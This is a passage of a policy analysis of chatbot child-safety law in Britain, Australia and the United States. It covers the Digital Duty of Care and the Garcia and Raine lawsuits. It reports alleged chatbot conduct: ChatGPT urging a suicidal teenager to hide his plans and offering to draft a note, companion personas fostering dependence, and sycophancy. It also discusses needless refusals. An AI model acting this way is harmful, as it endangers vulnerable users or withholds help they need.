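Ministers promised on 16 February to bring the remaining chatbots under the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties. On 18 March, the House of Lords voted to go further by making it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the existing regulatory system.

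### Two new powers

Two Acts that became law on 29 April 2026 let ministers close the gap through regulations, but neither closed it immediately. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), the first Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit serious offences. This power covers any internet service capable of generating AI content, whether or not it falls into one of the Online Safety Act's three original categories. Ministers can give these services the same illegal content duties that social media companies have, which are to assess the risk and take proportionate measures against it. If they do, providers of standalone chatbots will have an open duty of care, but only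 for illegal content.

The restriction to illegal content leaves out a lot, including advice on hiding weight loss from a parent and encouraging a lonely teenager to stay up talking, both of which are usually legal. English law makes it a crime to intentionally encourage suicide or serious self-harm, so Stephenson Harwood goes too far in listing encouragement of suicide and self-harm as dangerous but legal content. However, a language model has no obvious intention for a court to examine. Regulations could address this, because the new power lets ministers rewrite the Online Safety Act's provisions on bots.

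Legal harms to children come under the second Act, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. It lets ministers require a company to prevent or restrict children's access to a service or to particular features. The Act's examples include daily time limits and limits on the hours when children can use a service. These are specific restrictions, and it is hard to see how ministers could use this power to impose a general duty to make a chatbot safe. But "features" is a broad word, and ministers could perhaps treat simulated affection as one and keep it from under-18s, as New York has done.

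### What ministers have announced

The government announced its first chatbot restrictions in a progress statement on 15 June 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans to bar under-18s from chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Children will still be able to use general-purpose chatbots, but anyone who wants features that enable sexually explicit interaction will have to prove they are an adult.

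The July response added compulsory breaks for everyone under 18. An expert panel will advise on how often they should happen and how long they should last. Like California's one-hour limit, a break could cut off a child who needs to keep talking. Long sessions are not typical among teenagers, at least on ChatGPT, so a break would have to come early in a session to affect most of them. Companies will also need to know who is under 18, or make adults take breaks too.

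The plans for mental health advice are much less definite. Ministers promise to act on chatbots that give children harmful advice, and may ban children from using some chatbots if other measures fail. The medicines regulator can already act against a chatbot that claims to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. It is harder for the regulator to act against a general-purpose assistant that makes no such claim, even if teenagers regularly confide in it.

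Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt, and the regulations will set the exact definitions. The American experience suggests those definitions will matter a great deal.

The regulations expected in December will probably not contain the chatbot measures. The government has said this first set will ban social media companies from serving under-16s, and it wants the ban in force by spring 2027. Lewis Silkin reported in September that the new government under Andy Burnham would keep to its predecessor's timetable. Further regulations are due before Parliament by the summer of 2027. Separately, ministers must report by 31 December 2026 on their progress towards the illegal content rules for AI services, unless they publish draft regulations first. As of early December, they do not appear to have laid drafts under either power.

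| Duty or restriction | Which chatbots | Form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks from illegal content | Those within user-to-user or search services | Open duty with required assessments | In force |
| Assess and reduce risks from content harmful to children | The same, if children are likely to use them | Open duty, plus compulsory age checks in some user-to-user services | In force |
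| Keep children from pornography | Those that publish it | Specific restriction | In force |
| Illegal content duties for other AI services | Potentially any that generate content | Probably an open duty | Power exists; regulations awaited |
| No sexual chatbots or explicit features for under-18s | Sexual companions and general-purpose chatbots | Specific restriction | Announced |
| Compulsory breaks for under-18s | Most, with business uses exempt | Specific restriction | Announced; details undecided |
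| Action on harmful mental health advice | Undecided | Undecided | Under consideration |

Some groups that responded to the consultation asked for risk-based duties on chatbots, which would be closer to what Woods and Perrin proposed. The government said it would return to the idea. Of those who answered the full questionnaire, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion, but ministers share the concern and gave it as a reason for compulsory breaks. Nothing the government has firmly committed to so far would clearly stop a standalone companion chatbot from encouraging a 15-year-old to depend on it, even if the chatbot imposed every required break and produced no sexual or criminal content.

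## Australia's Digital Duty of Care

Australia has enacted the kind of general duty on chatbot companies that the British government has only said it will reconsider. Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 on 25 November. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the law takes effect in a year and replaces the industry codes and safety rules that online services follow today. Those include the code that governs chatbots.

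An official review found that Australia's online safety framework had not kept pace with changes online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). Ministers published a policy paper in May 2026, and Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* lists generative AI systems among the services the paper proposed to cover. On 8 September the government released an exposure draft, a version of the bill for public comment. Comments closed on 22 September, according to the law firm Mallesons' briefing *Digital duty of care* (2026).

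Communications minister Anika Wells introduced the bill on 15 October (Faisal, 2026, *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law*). The lower house passed it on 28 October with 23 amendments. The Coalition, the main conservative opposition, came out against it, so the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. The Greens obtained larger fines and a right for users to sue.

The law changed a good deal on the way, so commentary on the September draft can mislead.

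| | September draft | Law passed in November |
|---|---|---|
| Core duty | "Ensure" a safe online environment, so far as is reasonably practicable | "Take appropriate action to ensure" one, with the same limit |
| AI services | Those that let users generate material and share it | Those that generate material using AI, including chatbots, according to press reports |
| Simulated emotional intimacy | Not mentioned | A listed harm to children, if it also fosters dependence |
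| Adding new harms to the lists | The minister could do it | Parliament has to amend the Act |
| Excluded material | None listed | Journalism, entertainment, public health and other categories |
| Maximum penalty | 60,000 penalty units | A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue |
| Users' right to sue | None | Individuals and groups can sue |

### What the duty requires

The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would have required anyone responsible for an online service to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the final version as a requirement to "take appropriate action to ensure" such an environment, and Faisal reports that it keeps the "reasonably practicable" limit. The words "take appropriate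 action" make it clearer that the duty is an obligation of conduct, not of result.

The draft defined "safe" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A safe online environment was one that protected everyone in Australia from "seriously harmful material and conduct", and protected children from a second list of harms and from harms associated with a service's design features. A third part of the definition, about features such as endless feeds, applied only to under-16s on social media.

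The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) describes the two lists as they stood a week before the law passed. The list for everyone included child sexual abuse material, deepfake nudes, and encouragement of violence, self-harm or terrorism. The list for children included pornography, bullying and the promotion of hostile attitudes towards women, and ended with "any other material or conduct" that may cause serious harm to children. The draft's version of this last category referred to serious harm to "a child". The plural better fits a test of what harms children in general, which would spare companies some of the uncertainty that troubled the Ninth Circuit in California.

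Companies must also assess their risks every year. Under the draft, a company would have to identify in writing all reasonably foreseeable risks, along with the content, design features and systems that cause them, and rate how likely and how severe each risk is. It would then record what it is doing about each risk, how well it expects that to work, and why. It would need a new assessment before any change that could add to the risks, so a chatbot company might need one before releasing a new model or switching on memory. Failing to do an assessment would itself breach the duty.

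### Does the law cover a standalone chatbot?

The draft's clause on AI applied to a service that lets users both generate material with AI and share it through social media, messaging or certain other services. An image generator with a "post" button qualifies. A companion app without one might not, though copying a reply into a text message could count as sharing.

A chatbot that did not meet the sharing condition could probably still have come under the draft as a "designated internet service". The draft covered every service in this broad category from the existing Online Safety Act, and the industry code that already applies to chatbots is the code for that category.

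Reports of the final law are clearer that it covers chatbots. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists AI chatbot providers among the companies with duties, and Faisal says the law covers services that generate material using AI, including chatbots. Neither mentions a sharing condition. In Britain, whether a chatbot is covered can depend on whether it can search the web, but this doesn't seem to matter in Australia.

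Some small companies are exempt. Wells's examples were a café and a bookkeeper, whose websites are unlikely to hurt anyone. *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (The Queenslander, 2026) says the exemption is for small businesses, while *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports Wells as saying it covers only low-risk small businesses. The difference matters for companion apps because two or three people can build one on another company's model. A tiny company that sells simulated girlfriends to teenagers would still owe the duty under Wells's description.

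A chatbot company might try to use one exception in the draft, which said the duty did not require any action on lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults". An adult's conversation with a companion chatbot is private, but the exception probably wouldn't apply because the chatbot is not an adult.

### Emotional intimacy and dependence

In October Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed adding a kind of chatbot behaviour to the list of harms to children, and the government agreed. The amendment covers material or conduct that meets two conditions, according to a Guardian report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). It has to simulate emotional intimacy, and it has to be something that "encourages or fosters" dependence in a child "in place of human relationships". Shortly before the proposal, the prime minister,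 Anthony Albanese, had told Parliament that stories of people calling a chatbot their "best friend" should be a wake-up call.

The amendment is narrower than many reports suggest. Emotional intimacy alone does not meet the definition, as Bot Mutiny points out, although Stan writes that the law will bar chatbots from building it with children. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* adds that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots. The behaviour is also one item on a list of harms, so a company has to do what is reasonably practicable to protect children from it, but does not have to guarantee that it never occurs.

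To rely on the amendment, the eSafety Commissioner would have to prove several things.

The test is whether the chatbot simulates emotional intimacy. Transcripts and the standing instructions behind a persona would usually be enough to show this. "I've been thinking about you all day" simulates intimacy, while "Sorry you had a rough day" is ordinary politeness. On that test, it shouldn't matter whether the child was fooled, so a company could not defend itself by pointing to a notice that says the chatbot isn't human.

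It must also encourage or foster dependence. A character that asks a child to promise to come back tonight is encouraging dependence, whether or not the child returns. "Fosters" seems to refer more to effects over weeks, and the evidence might be failed attempts to quit or distress during an outage, both of which teenagers have described in posts about Character.AI. Long hours aren't enough by themselves, since a student may spend them on schoolwork. The quoted words don't mention intention, so the Commissioner probably wouldn't need proof that a company meant to make children dependent.

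The person who becomes dependent must be a child, which under this law means someone under 18. The Commissioner would therefore need to show that children use the service, and perhaps that the company knew or should have known this. A court may have to decide whether "a child" means a typical teenager or a particular child, such as an unusually lonely boy.

The hardest part to prove is that the dependence is "in place of human relationships". A girl who talks to a companion every night and sees her friends every weekend is probably outside the definition. If she has stopped seeing her friends, the company can argue that she lost them first and turned to the chatbot for comfort. The survey of Character.AI users by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues could not separate these explanations across hundreds of people, and separating them for one person will be no easier. The best evidence may be what the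 chatbot wrote. If it told her that her friends don't understand her and that it always will, it was encouraging her to replace them with it, whatever caused her loneliness.

Suppose a 15-year-old boy writes that his classmates ignored him all day. A chatbot might reply that it loves him and ask whether there is anyone at school he trusts. This reply simulates intimacy but directs him towards other people, so the amendment probably doesn't cover it. New York's 2026 law probably does, because it bans implying a personal relationship with a minor at all. If the chatbot instead told him to forget his classmates because he has someone better, both laws would probably cover it. The Australian definition better describes what people are worried about, but violations of New York's law are much easier to prove.

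Even then the Commissioner would have to show that the company failed to do something reasonably practicable about it.

### A persona for 15-year-olds

The draft listed the factors that determine what is reasonably practicable, a test that comes from workplace safety law. By the time the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee examined the bill, the list had moved to section 26A and still included privacy and cost (*Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, 2026). The factors below follow the draft's wording.

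A hypothetical companion app has a character called Juno. She is affectionate, remembers every conversation, and tells users she missed them. The app has 50,000 Australian users aged 15. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The first factor is the *likelihood* of the harm. Suppose the company estimates from its records that 2% of these users, or 1,000 teenagers, come to rely on Juno instead of friends. A real company would have to get this figure from its own data, because the published trials mostly recruited adults.

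Next is the *degree* of harm. Most of the 1,000 lose sleep and drift away from a few friends, but 50 stop going to school. These 50 would justify much more expense than the others, so the company needs to know how many there are, which an average wellbeing score across all 50,000 users would not show.

The next part of the test is what the company *knows, or ought reasonably to know*, about the risk and ways to reduce it, so never looking at its own data is no defence. The company should also know from the trial by Kirk and colleagues that making Juno only slightly less warm could leave users more attached to her. The draft's standard is what was reasonable at the time, so the company would not be liable for missing a study published a year later.

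Another consideration is the *availability and suitability* of remedies. The company could retrain Juno to stop telling users it missed them and to encourage them to see their friends. It could limit Juno's memory of 15-year-olds to information needed for their safety. It could also pay staff to read every conversation longer than an hour. Or it could remove all 15-year-olds from the service, which would protect them from Juno but might distress those most attached to it.

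The test addresses cost only after this, including whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". The table gives invented figures for a single year and assumes that the company adopts the measures in order.

| Measure | Extra cost | Further cases prevented | Cost per case | Effect on privacy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Retrain Juno's personality | A$300,000 | 300 | A$1,000 | Little or none |
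| Limit her memory | A$400,000 | 100 | A$4,000 | Positive: the app stores less |
| Have staff read long conversations | A$30 million | 50 | A$600,000 | Severe |

The company would very probably have to retrain Juno, since A$1,000 is not grossly disproportionate to the harm of a teenager losing her friends. It would probably have to limit the memory as well. It is much more doubtful that it would have to take the third measure, at least if that measure mostly prevents the milder cases.

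*Privacy* is the last factor, and the draft treats it in the same way as cost. The test is whether a measure's effect on the privacy that an ordinary reasonable person would expect is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Having strangers read teenagers' confessions might fail that test even if it were free. Limiting Juno's memory does well on both cost and privacy. The company also has to work out which users are 15, and privacy counts more heavily against an age check the more intrusive it is.

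If the company takes the first two measures and some teenagers still come to depend on Juno, it has probably complied.

The weak point in this reasoning is the estimate of cases prevented. An engineer can estimate the cost of retraining a model fairly well, but no published trial shows how many teenagers it would help. If retraining prevented 3 cases instead of 300, preventing each one would cost A$100,000, and the company would have a reasonable argument for doing nothing. The draft's risk assessment requires the company to record how effective it expects a measure to be and why, so a company that estimated 3 cases would have to justify that number.

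The draft also left open whether "cost" includes lost revenue. Suppose teenagers would cancel A$5 million worth of subscriptions if Juno became less affectionate. Including that loss would bring the cost of retraining to A$5.3 million, or nearly A$18,000 per case. A regulator should exclude lost revenue. Otherwise, the better a feature kept children talking, the more expensive it would be to remove and the stronger the company's excuse for keeping it.

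### Penalties and the right to sue

When Wells introduced the bill, the maximum penalty was A$109.2 million, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. The deal with the Greens added an alternative penalty of up to 5% of global revenue, which would be around A$10 billion for Meta, according to The Queenslander. For a companion start-up with revenue of A$4 million, 5% is only A$200,000, so the A$109.2 million maximum is the bigger threat.

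Under the draft, the Commissioner could start with a formal warning, or a direction requiring a company to take specified action, rather than a fine. A direction would turn the general duty into a precise instruction for one company, such as to retrain Juno, and disobeying it would carry its own penalty.

Individuals and groups will be able to sue a company that breaches its duty, a right that was added late. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University whom So quotes, notes that the original framework aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation. Stan reports that a separate complaints body will offer a faster alternative to suing.

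*Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the law could give people a clearer path to sue over "recognised psychological harm" linked to addictive features or harmful content. If "recognised" means a condition a psychiatrist could diagnose, a teenager with depression might have a claim, but one who lost sleep and fell behind at school might not. A claimant, unlike the Commissioner, would presumably also have to show that the company's breach caused the harm.

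Aashish Srivastava, a business law lecturer, said in a Monash University media release (quoted in So) that private claims could "materially strengthen accountability". This is plausible because the duty is so open-ended. Companies will learn what "reasonably practicable" means from decided cases, and private claims should produce more of them. The drawback is that the first companies sued will learn what the duty required only after breaching it.

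### Does the duty collapse into a list?

Some critics think the law is too narrow. Writing about the draft for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Michael Davis accepted that its obligations could conceivably extend to any type of risk, including risks to democracy, elections and media freedom. But he argued that this was unlikely in practice because the definition of a safe online environment focuses on harmful content and conduct. For chatbots, the equivalent worry is that companies will remove the listed material, switch off the named features, and consider the duty met.

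The draft's list of features supports him, because all five come from social media feeds: recommendation systems, endless feeds, counts of views and followers, posts that disappear after a time, and features of these kinds that work only when a user is logged in. A chatbot has no follower counts or disappearing posts. Its conversations come close to the draft's definition of an endless feed, which included a feed that grows "in response to the end-user's input", though few people would call a conversation a feed. The list did not include memory, personas, flattery or unprompted messages. Reports of the final law mention endless scroll and popularity meters as examples of addictive design, but no chatbot features. The October amendment comes closest to covering one, but it describes a behaviour and leaves companies to work out which features produce it.

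For children, though, Davis's criticism is only partly right. The draft said design features *include* the five, so a persona could count as one too, and it protected children from the harms of design features on any service. The final bill also kept the open-ended category of serious harm to children. Juno's maker could not satisfy the October amendment with a content filter alone, because dependence builds up over many conversations in which each reply may be harmless.

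The criticism is much stronger for adults. The draft's list for adults was closed except that the minister could add to it, and the government removed that power. The list covers a chatbot that encourages an adult to kill himself, but it does not appear to cover one that reinforces a woman's delusion that her neighbours are spying on her, unless the chatbot also encourages violence or something else on the list. Transluce found that some of the newest models still reinforce delusions or mania fairly often. The October amendment protects only children, so it also does not cover an adult who gives up his friends for an AI companion.

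### The censorship objection

The Coalition's complaint was almost the opposite of Davis's. The Liberal Party's statement on the September draft, *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, argued that child protection must not become an excuse for giving politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech, news and political debate, and objected in particular to the communications minister's power. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that some critics called the system of censorship "Orwellian".

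The government made real concessions. It dropped the minister's power to add harms and listed categories of material that companies have no duty to suppress, including journalism, academic research, entertainment, and public health or harm reduction information. With that power, a minister could have added a new chatbot harm within months, but now Parliament has to pass an amendment unless the harm is serious and affects children.

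The opposition still objected. Sarah Henderson, its communications spokeswoman, said that the bill undermined freedom of expression and rested on "undefined concepts of harm", and her party wanted a crackdown under existing laws instead. Wells replied that the clause on hostility to women was "not about disagreeing with feminism" but about protecting children from content that promotes hatred and violence. She argued more broadly that whoever builds a product should be responsible for its risks, and compared the law to compulsory seatbelts. The analogy is poor because a seatbelt rule specifies the safety device required, which this law does not do.

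Henderson's criticism of the open-ended category is fair, since nobody can list in advance everything that "may cause serious harm to children". But the bill's longest lists were fairly specific. The open-ended category also lets the law address harms that no legislator foresaw, and Parliament could not remove the vagueness without losing that benefit.

In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, also object to the breadth of the definitions. They want rules that target demonstrable harms and give companies clear obligations, and they warn of frivolous lawsuits and a threat to encryption. The encryption objection is weak for most chatbots, because the company's model has to read the messages to answer them.

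Censorship by a chatbot mostly takes the form of refusals. A 16-year-old might want to know what to do if a friend has taken too many pills at a party. Under the exclusion for harm reduction, the company has no duty to withhold the answer, but it has no duty to give one either. Parents may sue if the chatbot says something harmful, but the law's reported terms give nobody a similar claim if it refuses to help. A cautious company might therefore refuse more often than it should, unless the Commissioner treats needless refusals as a risk that the company must assess.

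## Negligence claims and the duty-of-care dispute in the United States

Australians will soon be able to sue chatbot companies for breaching a duty set by Parliament. The United States has no federal equivalent, but its courts already apply a much older duty of care under negligence law, which judges developed case by case. A company must take reasonable care not to injure the people who use its products. A court normally examines the company's conduct only after someone has been injured.

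### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence has four elements:

1. *Duty.* The company owed the injured person reasonable care.
2. *Breach.* It took less care than a reasonable company would have.
3. *Causation.* The injury would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable result.
4. *Damage.* The person suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates, such as injury or death.

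Companies sued for negligence can dispute that they owed a duty of care. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

To decide whether a company breached its duty of care, American lawyers often start from a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by its size, L. Courts treat B < P × L more as a guide than a calculation. The formula is less demanding than British workplace law, and would not require the £20,000 machine guard that *Edwards* probably does.

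Families usually add a claim for defective design. This is a form of strict liability, so they need to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous, not that the company was careless. In many states, they have to describe a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the company could have built at an acceptable cost without losing what makes the product useful. California law is more favorable to claimants, who can also win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If they argue about risks and benefits instead, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

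Social media companies have often escaped such claims through Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, by the technology policy group Public Knowledge, argues that Section 230 does not protect text a company's own model generates, but acknowledges that others disagree.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

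Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he began using the app shortly after he turned 14 and that his mental health then declined severely. Quimbee's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, recounts that a therapist who didn't know about the app thought social media was the problem. Setzer's parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and asked a character called Daenerys whether she wanted him to come home to her. The character said yes, and he killed himself moments later.

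Garcia's case was mainly about the app's design. She alleged that the app posed as a real person, and even a lover, to manipulate users like her son. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory feature that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about why Sewell died.

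The company had argued that its app was not a product. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway held it was one insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

The company's other main defence was free speech. It argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* calls the case law supporting this argument a "mountain". Conway wrote that the defendants had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model are speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that they are.

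People often misreport this ruling. Courthouse News, for example, wrote that the judge had found that language models are not speech. She had left the question open until the company produced evidence, as MLex correctly reported. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds this odd because the company was neither the listener nor clearly claiming to be the publisher.

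Two civil liberties groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) because they wanted a higher court to resolve the matter quickly. But Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026. The terms do not appear to be public, and a settlement is not a finding of fault. The case therefore produced an influential early ruling but no verdict on the facts and no final answer to the speech question.

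On 13 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs for the filing. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also mentions legal problems. Anyone with an unresolved claim may have to compete with the company's other creditors for payment.

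### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, he started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was confiding in it about his anxiety by late autumn. They allege that from January ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the sign hidden. They say it later offered to draft a suicide note.

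OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the company made its admission about long conversations when the family sued, and said at the same time that ChatGPT was trained to refer people to crisis lines.

The Raines' most specific allegations concern OpenAI's instructions to the model. They say ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told the model to give users a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The Raines say Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing fits their theory, but a boy whose condition was worsening might have used ChatGPT more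 under either policy.

OpenAI's old refusal rule is an obvious candidate for a reasonable alternative design, because the company had already used it. OpenAI could answer that refusals turn away people who need to talk. A stronger candidate might be a model that continues the conversation but never discusses methods and always encourages the user to tell someone.

The Raines also attack five features of GPT-4o. The alternatives in the table are illustrations, not proposals from the complaint.

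| Feature attacked | Possible alternative | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of intimate details | Keep only what safety requires | Deciding what safety requires |
| Human-like expressions of empathy | A plainer tone | May seem cold to someone in distress |
| Sycophancy | Train the model to challenge harmful beliefs | Telling harmful beliefs from unusual ones |
| Pressing users to continue | Stop ending replies with offers to go on | Some follow-up questions are useful |
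| Constant availability | Breaks or time limits | May cut off a user in a crisis |

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California joined Raine with eleven other cases and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026)). The Raines had opposed this. Lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)). A separate case is proceeding in federal court, where a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

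No court appears to have found OpenAI liable for a death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Causation may be the hardest element to prove, because many of the people in these cases were already in distress. Adam told ChatGPT that his grandmother and his dog had recently died. Sewell's therapist had a different explanation for his decline. Defendants will look for other causes, as social media companies already do. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the claimants' homes.

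Statistics alone may not prove a family's case, even if a chatbot is dangerous. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 severely distressed teenagers, ten would attempt suicide within a year anyway. If all 1,000 use a badly designed chatbot and 14 attempt suicide, the design has caused four attempts, but nobody can tell which four. Each family can show only a 4 in 14 chance, or 29%, that the chatbot caused the attempt. A civil court requires more than 50%, so on these figures alone all 14 would lose. The statistics would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk, and the effects in the randomised trials were mostly small.

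Families who sue have a transcript, a kind of evidence that is rare in product cases. If a boy writes that he wants someone to stop him and the chatbot talks him out of seeking help, a jury may reasonably conclude that the reply mattered. But the transcript can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions. The families must therefore persuade a court that suicide was a foreseeable result of the design, which is one reason they emphasise what OpenAI knew.

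State attorneys general can avoid much of this difficulty. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state can usually prove deception without proving that it caused a particular death. But a deception case is about what the company told the public, so a company that promised less might avoid one without making its chatbot any safer.

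### What Congress is considering

Congress could require companies to act before anyone is hurt, but the two chambers disagree about how. On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act by 267 to 117. The package omits the duty of care that senators consider essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August a Senate committee approved four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and several senators called the House package "toothless".

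The table covers the House package and the main proposals from senators.

| Bill | What it would require | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (House) | Protective default settings and parental controls on social media, limits on messaging, age checks for pornography, and safeguards for minors who use chatbots | Mostly specific rules |
| Kids Online Safety Act (Senate version) | Platforms must prevent and mitigate harms to minors | Duty of care |
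| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Chatbot companies would owe a duty of care | Duty of care specific to chatbots |
| AI LEAD Act | A developer whose system causes harm must show that it used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed, and must warn of foreseeable risks | Product liability |
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors, compulsory age verification, and regular reminders that a chatbot is not human | Bans and specific rules |
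| CHATBOT Act | Parents can limit time, adjust privacy settings, and turn off rewards and notifications | Specific rules |

The 2025 text of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act mainly covers social platforms, games, messaging and video streaming, so it might not apply to standalone chatbots. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, proposed by Senator Marsha Blackburn, addresses chatbots directly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a duty of this kind. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, argues on its behalf that lawsuits help only after children are hurt, and that parents cannot anticipate every way a chatbot might manipulate a child. The group's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) adds that companies should have to test their chatbots for risks to minors and publish the results. It also points out that companies can abandon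 voluntary safeguards when they no longer suit the business. Character.AI's bankruptcy supports the case for prevention, since a right to compensation is worth little if the company cannot pay.

Nonnecke's comparison with cars and toys is less persuasive. Safety laws did not destroy either industry, but they work largely through specific standards and tests, so the comparison supports detailed rules at least as well as an open-ended duty. She also expects courts to demand less of small start-ups, because a duty of care requires only what is reasonable. But negligence law does not normally lower the standard for a defendant with little money, so Congress would have to write that allowance into the statute, as the British Parliament did.

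Public Knowledge doubts that a new liability law is necessary, because existing product law may already cover chatbots. It fears that the AI LEAD Act would make open-source developers liable for harms caused by versions of their models that other people had altered. It also argues that the GUARD Act, as introduced, would effectively bar under-18s from using chatbots while leaving companies free to neglect adults' safety.

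The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but praises its emphasis on parents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticizes that emphasis. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objects to a federal mandate on how parents supervise teenagers' use of AI.

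### Does an open duty give fair notice?

People should be able to find out what the law requires before it punishes them. Ambrose complains that proposed chatbot laws rely on "nebulous" definitions of harm, and the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of California's design code for a similar reason.

Supporters can reply that companies already operate under this uncertainty. Negligence law has never listed the precautions a ladder manufacturer must take, and manufacturers cope by testing their products, studying accidents and watching what competitors do. This is a good answer about precautions but a less convincing one about harms, because negligence cases usually begin with an injury that everyone can recognise. A regulator enforcing a new statute might seek a penalty before anyone had been injured, over an effect on wellbeing that no court had previously treated as damage.

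The objection is therefore much stronger when the harm is undefined than when the precaution is. Congress could answer most of the objection by naming the harms, such as suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and letting companies choose the safeguards. It could also borrow the reasonable alternative design test, which would require a regulator to identify what the company should have built. However, a closed list of harms would miss those nobody has noticed yet.

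### Would companies suppress lawful speech?

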